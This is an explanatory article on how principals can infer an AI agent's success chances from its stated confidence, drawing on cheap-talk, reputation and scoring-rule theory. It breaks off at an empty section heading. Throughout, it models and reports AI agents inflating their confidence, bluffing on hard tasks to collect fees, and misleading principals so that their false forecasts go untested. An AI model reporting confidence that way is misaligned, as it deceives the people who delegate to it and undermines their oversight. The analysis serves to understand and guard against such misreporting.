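# Information asymmetry between AI agents and their principals: inferring confidence from words the agent chooses

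## What the principal cannot see, and how confidence is measured

Information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that the other cannot observe. It arises whenever a person or firm delegates work to an AI system. In economists' terms, the person or firm is the principal, who delegates the task and bears the result, and the AI system is the agent. The principal needs to know how likely the agent is to get the task right, but can usually judge this only from the text the agent writes. Economists have studied for decades what an uninformed principal can learn from an informed agent's messages, and much of their work applies to AI.

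*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) opens with a software engineer working through feature requests with a coding agent. For each request, the agent reports its confidence, and she either delegates the request or writes the feature herself. Suppose a working feature is worth 100 to her. Writing it herself takes effort she values at 30 and always works, which leaves her with 70. The agent charges 10 whether it succeeds or fails, so delegating leaves her with 100*p* − 10 on average, where *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds. She should delegate only if *p* is above 0.8. (In general, with value *r*, effort *e* and fee *c*, the threshold is 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.) But she doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from a message in which the agent describes itself as confident.

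Two steps separate that message from the success probability *p*, the actual chance that the agent's answer or action is correct. The first is the internal estimate, which is whatever information about that chance is present in the agent's computation. The second is the stated confidence, which the agent expresses in its output as a number or in words. The estimate can be wrong, and the agent can state a confidence that differs from it. The engineer cannot tell these two failures apart, since in both cases she reads a confident message and gets a broken feature, but a better estimate would fix only the first. Arghal and colleagues assume that the agent observes its true success probability, so in their model any distortion in its report comes from its incentives. Nobody can assume this of an agent in use, and whether language models have an internal estimate at all is a question for experiment.

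Some products already work this way. Since Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the coding agent Devin has marked its confidence in green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating is below green, it asks clarifying questions, and the answers can raise the rating. Cognition had found vague requests to be one of the biggest obstacles to success, so *p* depends on both the agent and the request. The same agent is more likely to succeed at the same feature when the request describes it properly. Cognition's documentation describes a green task as one the agent can handle alone and a red task as one best given to a human engineer. A team can also let a green rating start the implementation automatically. The colour is then the team's entire approval rule, the rule by which a principal decides from the agent's report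 whether to let it act.

The engineer could ignore the colours and rely on experience. Testers at the research lab Answer.AI tried something like this with an earlier version of the product. They reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) that they could find no pattern to predict which tasks would work, and that tasks similar to their early successes failed in unexpected ways. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, but the engineer still cannot tell from a higher average success rate which of today's requests will fail.

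### Why the principal has only text

A language model generates text piece by piece and computes a probability for each piece, called the token probability. These probabilities are an obvious place to look for doubt, but most customers cannot see them, because the strongest models run on their developers' servers and customers reach them through an interface that mainly exchanges text. The benchmark *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn token probabilities for its reasoning models, Anthropic had never offered them, and Google had switched them off for Gemini 3. No frontier developer gave access to a model's internal activations. Thirteen of the benchmark's methods for estimating uncertainty need token probabilities, activations or attention patterns, so none of them could run on the three companies' current models.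 In about half of the calls to Gemini, the reply also lacked the confidence figure that the researchers had requested.

So researchers are often in the engineer's position. *System1-Arena* (2026) compared models on classification decisions by having the closed models write a numerical probability for each permitted option in the reply, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

Many current models also produce a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, which might show hesitation, but access to it is partial too. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's reasoning models through its Azure cloud, says in its documentation that the reply gives the number of reasoning tokens but leaves out their content. Customers can request a summary but may not get one, and trying to extract the raw reasoning by other means can lead to suspension. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 describes reasoning items that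 the interface returns in encrypted form. Customers who manage their own conversation history can send these items back with the next request but cannot read them.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Anyone can download the weights and inspect them, along with the token probabilities. This helps, but no weight or activation is labelled "confidence". Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, make the general point that reading out the parameters is easy but working out which computation they jointly carry out is hard. Token probabilities apply to the next piece of text, and a model can phrase one correct answer in many ways, so a low probability for a particular wording need not reflect doubt about its content.

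The engineer can ask the agent how sure it is, but the same weights, shaped by the same training, produce both the code and the answer. If the agent has misread the feature request, it will judge its code against the misreading and may well find it excellent. Its answer is therefore useful but hardly independent evidence of whether the code is right.

The law's traditional remedy, a duty to disclose, does little for a principal who cannot tell whether the agent has disclosed what it knows. Under the American common law of agency, a human agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows, or should know, the principal would want. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that nobody has settled how to determine what an AI agent "knows", or whether it communicates that knowledge accurately.

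The remaining option is to check the work, which is often what the principal hoped to avoid. Delegating saves the engineer 20, the difference between her effort and the fee. If reading and testing the agent's code takes effort worth 20, even a flawless agent saves her nothing. Kenneth Arrow remarked in 1968, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that a principal selects an agent for specialised knowledge and so can never hope to check its performance completely. AI may make this worse. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI output can signal competence and trustworthiness without being accurate, which moves the burden of verification onto the human. Fluent prose and tidy code used to be some evidence of care, because they took care to produce. Cognition advises its customers to pick tasks that are easy to verify, ideally by automatic tests, and to avoid ambiguous ones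 that can merely appear to have gone well. This is sensible advice, but it limits the agent to tasks where its confidence matters least, because the principal can easily check the result.

### Principals, agents and the firms behind them

Economists divide information asymmetries by timing. Hidden information is what the agent knows before the principal delegates, such as a job candidate's real abilities or, for a used-car dealer, the state of the engine. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards, out of the principal's sight, such as slacking on the job. Hidden information leads to the problem called adverse selection, and hidden action leads to moral hazard. In the coding case, the hidden information is how well the request fits what the agent can do, and the hidden action is, for instance, whether it ran the tests it mentions. A statement of confidence made before work starts concerns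 hidden information, while a closing message that all tests pass concerns both.

Economists built principal-agent theory for people who know their own interests and pursue them, and Kolt doubts that all of it applies to AI agents. The usual problem with human agents is motivation, but with AI agents it is often competence. A customer-service system that misstates a company's policy, for example, typically does so because it lacks the ability to answer correctly. Not every overconfident report should therefore be treated as strategic, but the framework is still useful because the principal cannot tell the two cases apart and has to allow for both. *The Confidence Game* models an agent that may be honest or strategic and, separately, of high or low ability. The user has to learn about both traits from the same reports and outcomes. A single failure after a confident report reveals very little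 about either, because the agent may have overestimated itself, exaggerated, or accurately reported 95% confidence and met the one case in twenty in which it fails.

If the agent's report serves someone's interests, it may be unclear whose. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, the agent collects a fee each time the user delegates. With a language model, the fee goes to the developer that trained it or the business that deploys it, rather than to the model itself, and these may be different firms with different aims. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an AI agent may serve while it appears to work for the user alone. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's owner, who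 keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal, on whose behalf it acts. A vendor can own the agent while the customer holds the authority over what it may do, as with the engineer and her coding agent.

The party that gains from a confident report is therefore a firm, and the party that writes it is a model. Training and instructions connect the two. No one at the firm has to intend a distortion. Arghal and colleagues point to the standard practice of tuning models on human feedback, which earlier studies found to induce sycophantic and deceptive behaviour. Nor does the firm's interest always favour inflation. A vendor that gives refunds for failed tasks would prefer its agent to turn down the hopeless ones. Which way the pressure runs depends on the contract, and the engineer may know little about that either. (Why a report that costs nothing to send loses its meaning under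 such pressure is a matter for theory.)

An AI agent also differs from a human adviser in ways that help the principal. Its owner can copy it, so thousands of customers deal with what is in effect the same adviser, and their combined results could form a larger track record than any individual consultant's. It can attempt one task several times from a fresh start, with no memory of its earlier answer and no reluctance to contradict it. Researchers with access to the weights can examine it while it works. All of these advantages take resources to use. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the computation needed for repeated sampling grows with the number of samples times the length of the task. Taking ten samples at each step of a 200-step job, for example, turns 200 model calls into 2,000.

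A human adviser can lose a bonus, a licence or a client, but an AI agent has no money of its own at stake. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that robots do not necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has noted that building in a concern for the agent's own funds would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. The vendor can put up money in the agent's place, but the incentive then falls on the vendor.

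### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Nobody can score a single statement of confidence, because an agent that gives itself a 70% chance of success and fails may still have estimated the chance correctly. Scoring requires a batch of cases. Suppose two agents state their confidence on the same 100 feature requests, of which 70 succeed. Agent A states 70% for every request. Agent B states 95% for 60 of them, of which 57 succeed, and 32.5% for the other 40, of which 13 succeed.

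Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. Both agents are perfectly calibrated: 70 of 100 is 70%, 57 of 60 is 95%, and 13 of 40 is 32.5%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the reports into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The result is zero for both agents. A well-known weakness of this measure is that an agent can get a perfect score by knowing only its overall success rate and repeating it every time, as agent A illustrates.

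Agent A's confidence lacks discrimination, the capacity to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as chance, because every such pair is a tie. Agent B scores about 0.857. For comparison, *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to estimate from the outside whether a language model's response is correct, and it reached 0.862 on new responses from the seven models it had learned from. The AUROC depends only on the order of the reported confidences, so an agent could halve every number it states and keep its score.

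The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Agent A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. For agent B, the 60 confident cases contribute 2.85 and the 40 doubtful ones 8.775, for an average of 11.625 / 100, or about 0.116. Since both agents are perfectly calibrated, the whole difference comes from B's sorting.

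A third agent shows why one number is not enough. Agent C sorts the requests exactly as B does but inflates its confidence, reporting 99% for the better group and 90% for the worse. The last column of the table gives the engineer's result over 100 requests if she believes each agent and applies her 80% threshold.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Engineer's total |
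|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 7,000 |
| B | 95% on 60, 32.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.116 | 7,900 |
| C | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 0.254 | 0.857 | 0.249 | 6,000 |

With agent A the principal never delegates, so its reports gain her nothing. With B she delegates the 60 good prospects and writes the other 40 features herself. With C she delegates everything and does worse than she would have without an agent. C also has the worst Brier score of the three. Yet if she has kept a record and knows that C succeeds about a third of the time when it says "90%", she can use C's reports as she would use B's and collect the same 7,900. A record can't help her with A, because A's reports don't distinguish good prospects from bad ones, so a well-informed principal can correct for bad calibration but not for missing discrimination.

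B's advantage also depends on the stakes. B helps because the engineer's threshold of 80% lies between 32.5% and 95%. If writing a feature cost her only 12, the threshold would be 98%, and she would do everything herself whether she asked A or B.

Researchers often report several of these measures together, which can show how much worse a system performs when token probabilities are hidden. *R2V Agent* (2026) describes a system that decides when a small language model should ask for help. On engineering tasks in a computer terminal, removing the token probabilities lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 90.9% and raised the expected calibration error from 0.162 to 0.238. A substitute built from a separate checking model's scores brought these back to 92.8% and 0.181, with a Brier score of 0.204. On a standard set of coding problems, removing the token probabilities lowered the success rate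 by only half a percentage point.

Devin's colours are harder to score. Cognition, the vendor, reports that green sessions were twice as likely as red ones to end in a change that the customer merged into its code. This is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration, because the colours aren't probabilities. The engineer also can't tell from the ratio alone whether to act on green. Success rates of 90% and 45% would fit it, as would 40% and 20%, but green would meet her threshold only in the first case. The person deciding whether to merge may also have seen the colour first.

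She could work out the rates from her own results, but she learns how the agent performs only when she delegates, a limit that Arghal and colleagues build into their model. If she follows agent B's reports, she will see the outcomes of the 60 requests she hands over and can confirm that about 95% succeed. She writes the other 40 herself, so she never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded on 32.5% of them.

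## Theory: confidence reports that cost nothing to send

An agent loses nothing by writing that it is confident, and the principal cannot verify the claim when she reads it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Cheap talk can be informative, but how much it can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out this relationship in *Strategic Information Transmission* for an informed adviser and a decision-maker who must act on the advice.

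### A biased agent can only be vague

Suppose the agent's success probability *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. The principal chooses a level of reliance between 0 and 1, such as the share of the agent's work she accepts without review. She wants this level to equal *p*, while the agent wants it to equal *p* + 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level she chooses and the level that side wants. Both know the agent's bias is 0.1.

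The agent can't just report *p*. If the principal believed its number, an agent with *p* = 0.5 would say 0.6 and get exactly what it wants. If she subtracts 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the agent does better to say 0.7. Any exact scale has this problem. A few broad ranges can still work, if they are so broad that claiming the next range up would overshoot what the agent wants.

With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly send two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A principal who hears the first expects *p* to be 0.15 on average, so she sets her reliance on the agent at 0.15. When she hears the second, she sets it at 0.65. An agent with *p* = 0.3 would like her to choose 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. Agents with a lower *p* prefer the low message and those with a higher *p* prefer the high one, so neither gains by lying.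 This is an equilibrium because neither the principal nor the agent can do better by changing its behaviour while the other's stays the same.

Wolitzky (2024) derives the condition behind these numbers in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT. Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Here that is 0.4, so ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale exactly. Three ranges would need lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, more than the scale's length of 1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the second range would have to be at least a full unit longer than the first, so no informative message is possible.

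The top range is always the widest, because the agent is biased upwards. For example, a bias of 0.05 leaves room for three messages: red for success probabilities up to 13%, yellow for those from 13% to 47%, and green for everything above. A red rating is quite precise, but a green one could mean a 50% chance of success or near certainty.

Vague messages leave both the principal and the agent worse off than exact ones would. With no message, the principal's expected squared error is 0.083, and the two messages in the first example reduce it to 0.031. The agent's expected loss is always the principal's plus the square of the bias, so the agent would also prefer to report *p* exactly. But it can't commit to doing so in advance, because it will want to break the commitment once it knows *p*. Even the two-message equilibrium isn't guaranteed. If the principal ignores the agent's messages, the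 agent has no reason to make them meaningful, so this "babbling" is also an equilibrium, whatever the bias.

The software engineer who pays a fee for each delegated feature is in a worse position than this principal. Her agent wants her to delegate regardless of *p*. If some message made her more likely to delegate, the agent would always send it, so she would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky lists this among the cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

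A sender can sometimes compare two options credibly even when its rating of each would not be credible. In an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, but it can credibly say which good is better because it earns the same from either. This comparison raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. A coding agent could tell the engineer which of two requests it is more likely to get right, though she still wouldn't know whether the better one clears her threshold. Wolitzky doubts how robust such equilibria are. They require the seller to be exactly indifferent between the goods, so they might fail if a vendor earned slightly more from one kind of request.

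### The wish to look well informed

Repeated dealings are the obvious fix, since an agent that misleads the engineer may lose her future business. Joel Sobel showed in 1985 that they can make a sender more honest, because it wants to build credibility. But an adviser may also want a reputation for being well informed, and this can distort its reports even if it has no stake in the principal's decision.

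Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who receives private evidence about some fact and reports on it. An evaluator later learns the fact, compares it with the report and revises her opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion, and may report dishonestly to improve it. Suppose an engineer asks whether a software release is safe, when 80% of releases are safe and the expert's evidence is right 70% of the time. If the evidence suggests that the release is unsafe, the chance that it is safe is still 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so the expert is more likely to look right by saying "safe". An expert with reassuring evidence says the same, so the engineer learns nothing from the report, although she might well have held back a release that was only 63% likely to be safe. Honest reporting works in this example only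 if between 30% and 70% of releases are safe.

When the evidence is finer, even this range disappears. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty then fails for almost any prior belief about the fact and almost any way of valuing reputation. In their main examples, the expert shifts its report towards what the evaluator already expects, because a surprising prediction is more likely to look like the product of bad evidence.

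The pressure can reverse if the expert knows its own ability and the evaluator expects it to report its overall belief. More able experts have better evidence and so hold more extreme beliefs, which tempts an expert to exaggerate in order to look able. This case seems closer to that of an AI agent stating its confidence, because the agent is also reporting a belief. The expert doesn't fool a rational evaluator on average in either case, because the evaluator allows for the distortion. But the evaluator gets a less detailed message than the expert could have given, and consulting rival experts doesn't restore the detail. If the experts' evidence is independent, each reports just as it would alone, even when it cares about its standing relative to the others.

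### When an expert admits that it does not know

A principal would often be satisfied if an agent answered when it knew the answer and otherwise said "I don't know". *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) explains why checking the answers isn't enough to make an agent do this. In the paper's model, some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A competent expert learns the answer to an answerable question and recognises an unanswerable one, while an incompetent expert learns nothing in either case. Suppose half of the experts are competent, 40% of the questions are answerable, and the likelier of two answers is right 60% of the time. Experts care only about how competent the principal thinks they are.

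Suppose the principal checks every answer against the truth. An expert who says "I don't know" may be incompetent, or may be competent but facing an unanswerable question, so the principal puts the chance that it is competent at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. If the expert guesses instead, it has a 60% chance of being right and passing for competent. A wrong guess reveals that it didn't know, just as admitting it would have. The principal can't infer anything worse, because a competent expert with an unanswerable question has the same reasons to guess as an incompetent one. Guessing therefore yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75 on average, twice as much as honesty, so no expert says "I don't know".

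Suppose the principal also learns whether the question was answerable. A competent expert with an unanswerable question will then admit ignorance, which keeps her opinion of it at 50%. Any answer would show that it answers unanswerable questions, and her opinion would fall to zero. An incompetent expert doesn't know which kind of question it has. If it admits ignorance, her opinion will be 50% if the question was unanswerable and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.30. Guessing helps it only if the question was answerable and the guess is right, for an average of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. So it also admits ignorance. But if half of the questions were answerable instead of 40%, admitting ignorance would average 0.25 and guessing 0.30, so incompetent experts would start to guess while competent ones stayed honest.

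If experts care even slightly about the quality of the decision, checking whether questions were answerable can be enough to make them honest, even if no one checks their answers. In the example, they are fully honest as long as no more than a third of the questions are answerable. If the principal checks only the answers, experts with the same slight concern still guess every time. Backus and Little suggest peer review as a practical way to check answerability, with other experts judging whether the question could have been answered. For the engineer, this might mean asking a colleague whether a request contained enough information to implement it, or slipping in a few requests that no one could fulfil.

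The negative result depends on a disputable restriction. Backus and Little do not let the principal threaten to treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, because she would have no grounds for that belief after seeing a wrong guess. Without the restriction, honesty is sometimes possible. A firm with a fixed policy of dropping any agent after one confident error might achieve something similar, but it would drop good agents along with bad ones. The positive result requires competent agents to recognise unanswerable questions.

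### The Confidence Game

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model and in the main case of Backus and Little's, experts gain only from their reputation. Arghal and colleagues add the fee. Their user repeatedly faces the engineer's choice. The agent observes whether each task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. Honest agents always report truthfully, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most in fees over time. An agent's ability is the share of tasks that are easy for it. The user knows how common each type of agent is but not which type she has.

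A single round with one level of ability shows how the types interact. Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself takes effort she values at 6, and the agent's fee is 2. She gets 4 by doing the work herself, so she delegates only if the agent's chance of success is at least 0.6. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.3 on hard ones, and 40% of tasks are easy. A strategic agent always claims high confidence because it has nothing to lose in a single round.

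If half of the agents are honest, high reports come from all the easy tasks (40% of the total) and from the hard tasks of strategic agents (another 30%). A task with a high report then succeeds with probability (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.7, or 0.64, so the principal delegates. If only a fifth are honest, the probability is 0.57 and she doesn't delegate; she breaks even when one third are honest.

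| Share of honest agents | Tasks with a high report | Success chance after a high report | User's best response to a high report | Her average result per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 0.90 | Delegate | 5.2 |
| One half | 70% | 0.64 | Delegate | 4.3 |
| One third | 80% | 0.60 | Indifferent | 4.0 |
| One fifth | 88% | 0.57 | Do it herself | 4.0 |
| None | 100% | 0.54 | Do it herself | 4.0 |

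The agents in every row use the same words, so the value of a high report depends on the mix of agents who send it. In the fourth row, even an honest agent with an easy task loses a job that both it and the user would have wanted it to have. When half of the agents are strategic, the user still delegates, but she loses three quarters of what she could have gained from honest agents.

Arghal and colleagues summarize the comparison as a trust index, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task rather than from a bluff. The index is 0.4 / 0.3, or 1.33, when half of the agents are honest, and in this example the user needs it to be at least 1. Above that cutoff, the result is conditional trust, where she delegates after a high report and every strategic agent sends one. Below it, the result is distrust, where she does everything herself regardless of the report. Blind trust, where she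 delegates regardless of the report, can also occur if the agent's reputation for ability is very high and its honesty is in real doubt.

Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in any round. Suppose the user believed that they all reported honestly. She would then assume that every high report came from an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail one time in ten. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed.

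In a two-round model, where the second round represents the rest of the relationship, how much the agent inflates its confidence in the first round depends on its reputation and its patience. Take the same example, with half of the agents honest and the user delegating only after high reports. Suppose strategic agents claim high confidence on every task. One failure then cuts the user's belief that an agent is honest from 50% to 8%, and she doesn't hire it again. A low report earns nothing now, but it convinces her that the agent is honest and guarantees the next fee. A bluff on a hard task earns the fee now, but 70% of the time it fails and the agent loses the next fee. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee at more than 0.7 times the next one.

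A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop altogether, because then the user would put failures down to bad luck again and bluffing would carry no penalty. In the example it bluffs on about 10% of its hard tasks, the rate at which one failure leaves the user undecided about hiring it again. After a high report in that round, the chance of success is 0.86 instead of 0.64. So reputation makes high reports much more reliable here, as long as the agent cares enough about future business. Making the agent even more patient doesn't reduce its bluffing further, and changes only how often the user forgives a failure.

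A very good reputation removes this discipline. When more than about 85% of agents are honest, the user keeps trusting an agent that has failed, so strategic agents inflate fully however patient they are. Arghal and colleagues call this region robust and the middle one, from about 43% to 85%, fragile. Between one third and about 43%, the reputation is exposed. If every strategic agent inflates there, a high report is so suspicious that the agent loses its next fee even if it succeeds. Full inflation therefore takes more impatience than in the fragile region, because an agent that bluffs is certain to give up the next fee. It inflates fully only if it values the current fee above the next one, and otherwise it inflates partly. The percentages are specific to this example, but the three regions are general.

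If the agent can have either of two levels of ability, each report can change the user's beliefs about both its honesty and its ability, sometimes in opposite directions. A report of low confidence makes the agent look more honest but less able, since able agents get fewer hard tasks.

The model also allows an agent to understate its confidence. The user sees an outcome only when she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can keep her from seeing the failure by persuading her not to delegate. But strategic agents report low confidence on easy tasks only if she treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make a high report a good sign by reporting high confidence on every easy task, and strategic agents can reverse this only if they outnumber honest ones. Under-reporting therefore requires the user to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest, whatever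 the fee, effort or reward. Even then, the agent also overstates its confidence on some hard tasks. A customer seems unlikely to settle into this pattern with a coding agent, so inflation is the more useful prediction.

### Does a deployed model fit the assumptions?

The theory assumes a strategic agent that works out which report gives it the highest payoff. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting eight language models in the sender's position in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model received the true state, its bias and the payoffs, then wrote a message. The models announced the true state plus their bias instead of retreating into broad ranges, so with a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.08, a typical message was 0.58. At a bias of 0.12, their messages scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full revelation), where the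 best equilibrium allows 0.18. This average excludes one model that broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, hardly changed the results.

A principal who knows the agent's bias can subtract this kind of exaggeration. One who doesn't will be misled, and the engineer rarely knows how her agent's training has tilted its reports. The reasoning models were able to play strategically. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. The payoffs in this test were also only described in a prompt. A model that ignores such a description may still have learned to sound confident from training that rewarded it, and Arghal and colleagues found that a model in their own game bluffed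 on many hard tasks.

Economic theory covers agents that lie less than would maximise their payoffs. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes two extremes: cheap talk, where lying costs nothing, and verifiable disclosure, where an agent can withhold information but cannot lie. Between them are agents for whom lying itself has some cost. A model trained to be honest may be one of these, though nobody can infer the size of that cost from its behaviour in one game. It seems best to treat the fee-maximising agent as a warning about what incentives encourage, and to leave open how far any given model behaves that way.

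The assumption that the agent knows its success probability has less support. In the following studies, models overestimated their success even though they stood to earn no fee from their estimates. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chance of completing a computer task before they began. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, and two small models did so by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, likewise found that every model they tested overestimated its success on short programming tasks. Models can remain overconfident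 even after finishing the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent reviewing its completed work predicted 77% success when the true rate was 22%.

Such errors do the same damage as dishonesty. In the single round with half of the agents honest, if honest agents mistake a third of their hard tasks for easy ones, the success chance after a high report falls from 0.64 to 0.60. That is the same as if only a third of the agents were honest and none of those made mistakes. The errors also make strategic agents harder to detect. When honest agents know their own chances, a failure after a high report cuts the user's belief in the agent's honesty from 50% to 8%. With these errors, it falls only to 28%, because honest agents also fail more often after high reports.

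## Theory: paying for accuracy while acting on the report

In the cheap-talk models, an agent that exaggerated risked only its reputation. A principal who eventually sees whether the agent succeeded can penalize exaggeration by tying the agent's pay to the accuracy of its stated confidence. With the right formula, an agent that cares only about this pay does best by stating exactly what it believes. But the principal usually uses the report to decide whether to let the agent act, and an agent that cares about that decision again has a reason to distort its report.

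### Why a proper scoring rule draws out the truth

Suppose an agent believes it will succeed with probability *p* and reports *r*, and the principal deducts the Brier score from its pay. It loses (1 − *r*)² if it succeeds and *r*² if it fails, so its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report affects only the term (*r* − *p*)², which is zero if the agent reports *p* and positive otherwise. The other term reflects real uncertainty about the outcome. An agent that believes the probability is 50% but reports 70% expects to lose 0.04 more than if it had reported 50%. A payment formula is a strictly proper scoring rule if, as here, the agent maximizes its expected payment only by reporting what it actually believes.

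Some natural formulas fail this test. Suppose the principal pays *r* after a success and 1 − *r* after a failure, so that the agent earns the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An agent that believes success is 51% likely then does best by reporting 100%, because its expected pay rises with *r* whenever *p* is above a half. Paying the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome is strictly proper. This log score is much harsher than the Brier score near certainty, and an agent that reports 100% and fails has an infinite loss.

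*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes the geometry common to all such rules. An honest agent's expected payment, plotted against its belief, is a curve that bends upwards. Each report has a straight line showing the expected payment for making that report at every belief. The line touches the curve where the belief equals the report and runs below it everywhere else. The gap between line and curve at the agent's true belief is the expected payment it loses by lying. Under the Brier score this gap is (*r* − *p*)², where *r* is the report and *p* is the belief, so the agent loses very little by telling a small lie. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points lowers its expected payment by 0.01, and exaggerating by 30 points lowers it by 0.09.

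A proper score draws out the agent's belief, which may be wrong. An agent that sincerely overestimates its chances will report the overestimate and lose money on it. (Whether a developer can improve a model's estimates by using such scores as training rewards is a question for experiment.)

### When the forecast changes what happens

The standard theory assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out. Delegation often violates this assumption. If a coding agent gives a vague request a 30% chance of success, the engineer may add the missing details, and the agent may then succeed at a request it had honestly rated as doubtful.

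Sometimes no forecast can be right, because people's response to it changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever forecasters put the chance of many Covid-19 cases above a half. If distancing always prevents a wave and a wave always comes without it, a high forecast leads to few cases and a low one leads to many. The remedy is to give a separate forecast for each possible response, as an agent does when it says "30% as written, 80% with the missing details".

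However, the principal can test only the forecast for the option she chooses, which gives even an agent with no stake in her choice a reason to mislead her. Suppose an engineer can try to fix a bug with a rewrite, which has a 60% chance of working, or a quick patch, which has a 10% chance. She will choose whichever the agent rates higher and deduct that option's Brier score from the agent's reward. If the agent is honest, she chooses the rewrite, and the agent's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it rates the rewrite at 5% and the patch at 10%, she chooses the patch, and its expected loss is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The agent gains by steering her to the patch because a near-certain failure is easier to predict, and its false forecast for the rewrite is never tested.

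Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They showed that a principal who always picks the best-looking option can get a single expert to reveal which option is best. But if she picks this way using a decision market, where several experts revise a shared forecast in turn and earn money for improving it, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting optimal. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%, while an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. Correcting A's figure earns the expert nothing, because the manager will still hire B and never find out whether A would have finished on time. If the expert also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert profits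 from correcting A's figure.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly optimal only if the manager takes every option with some positive probability, however bad it looks. She must also divide each score by the probability of the option she took. In the bug example, the engineer could choose the better-rated fix 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, multiplying the score by 20 when she takes the less likely one. The agent's expected score is then the sum of its expected scores on both forecasts, whichever fix she favours, so it gains nothing by steering her. However, she knowingly takes the worse-rated fix one time in 20. She can do this less often, but if she does it one time in 1,000, she has to multiply the score by 1,000, and the worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

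### An expert with a stake in the decision

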